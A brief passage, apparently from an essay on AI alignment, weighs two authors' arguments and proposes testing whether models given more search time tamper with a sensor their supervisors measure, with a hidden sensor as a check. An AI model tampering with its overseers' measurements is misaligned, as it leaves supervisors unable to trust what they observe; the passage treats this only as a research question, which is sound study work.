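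Grace's argument would gain support if models trained on particular people's values became hard to tell apart from those people, even in decisions that the training never covered. Jenner and Treutlein's would gain support if models that looked equally good in ordinary use began to differ when given more time to search for a solution, especially if the extra time led them to tamper with what their supervisors were measuring. Researchers can test this on current models by giving each one ten minutes, an hour and a day for the same difficult task, with a sensor it can alter and a hidden one it can't.
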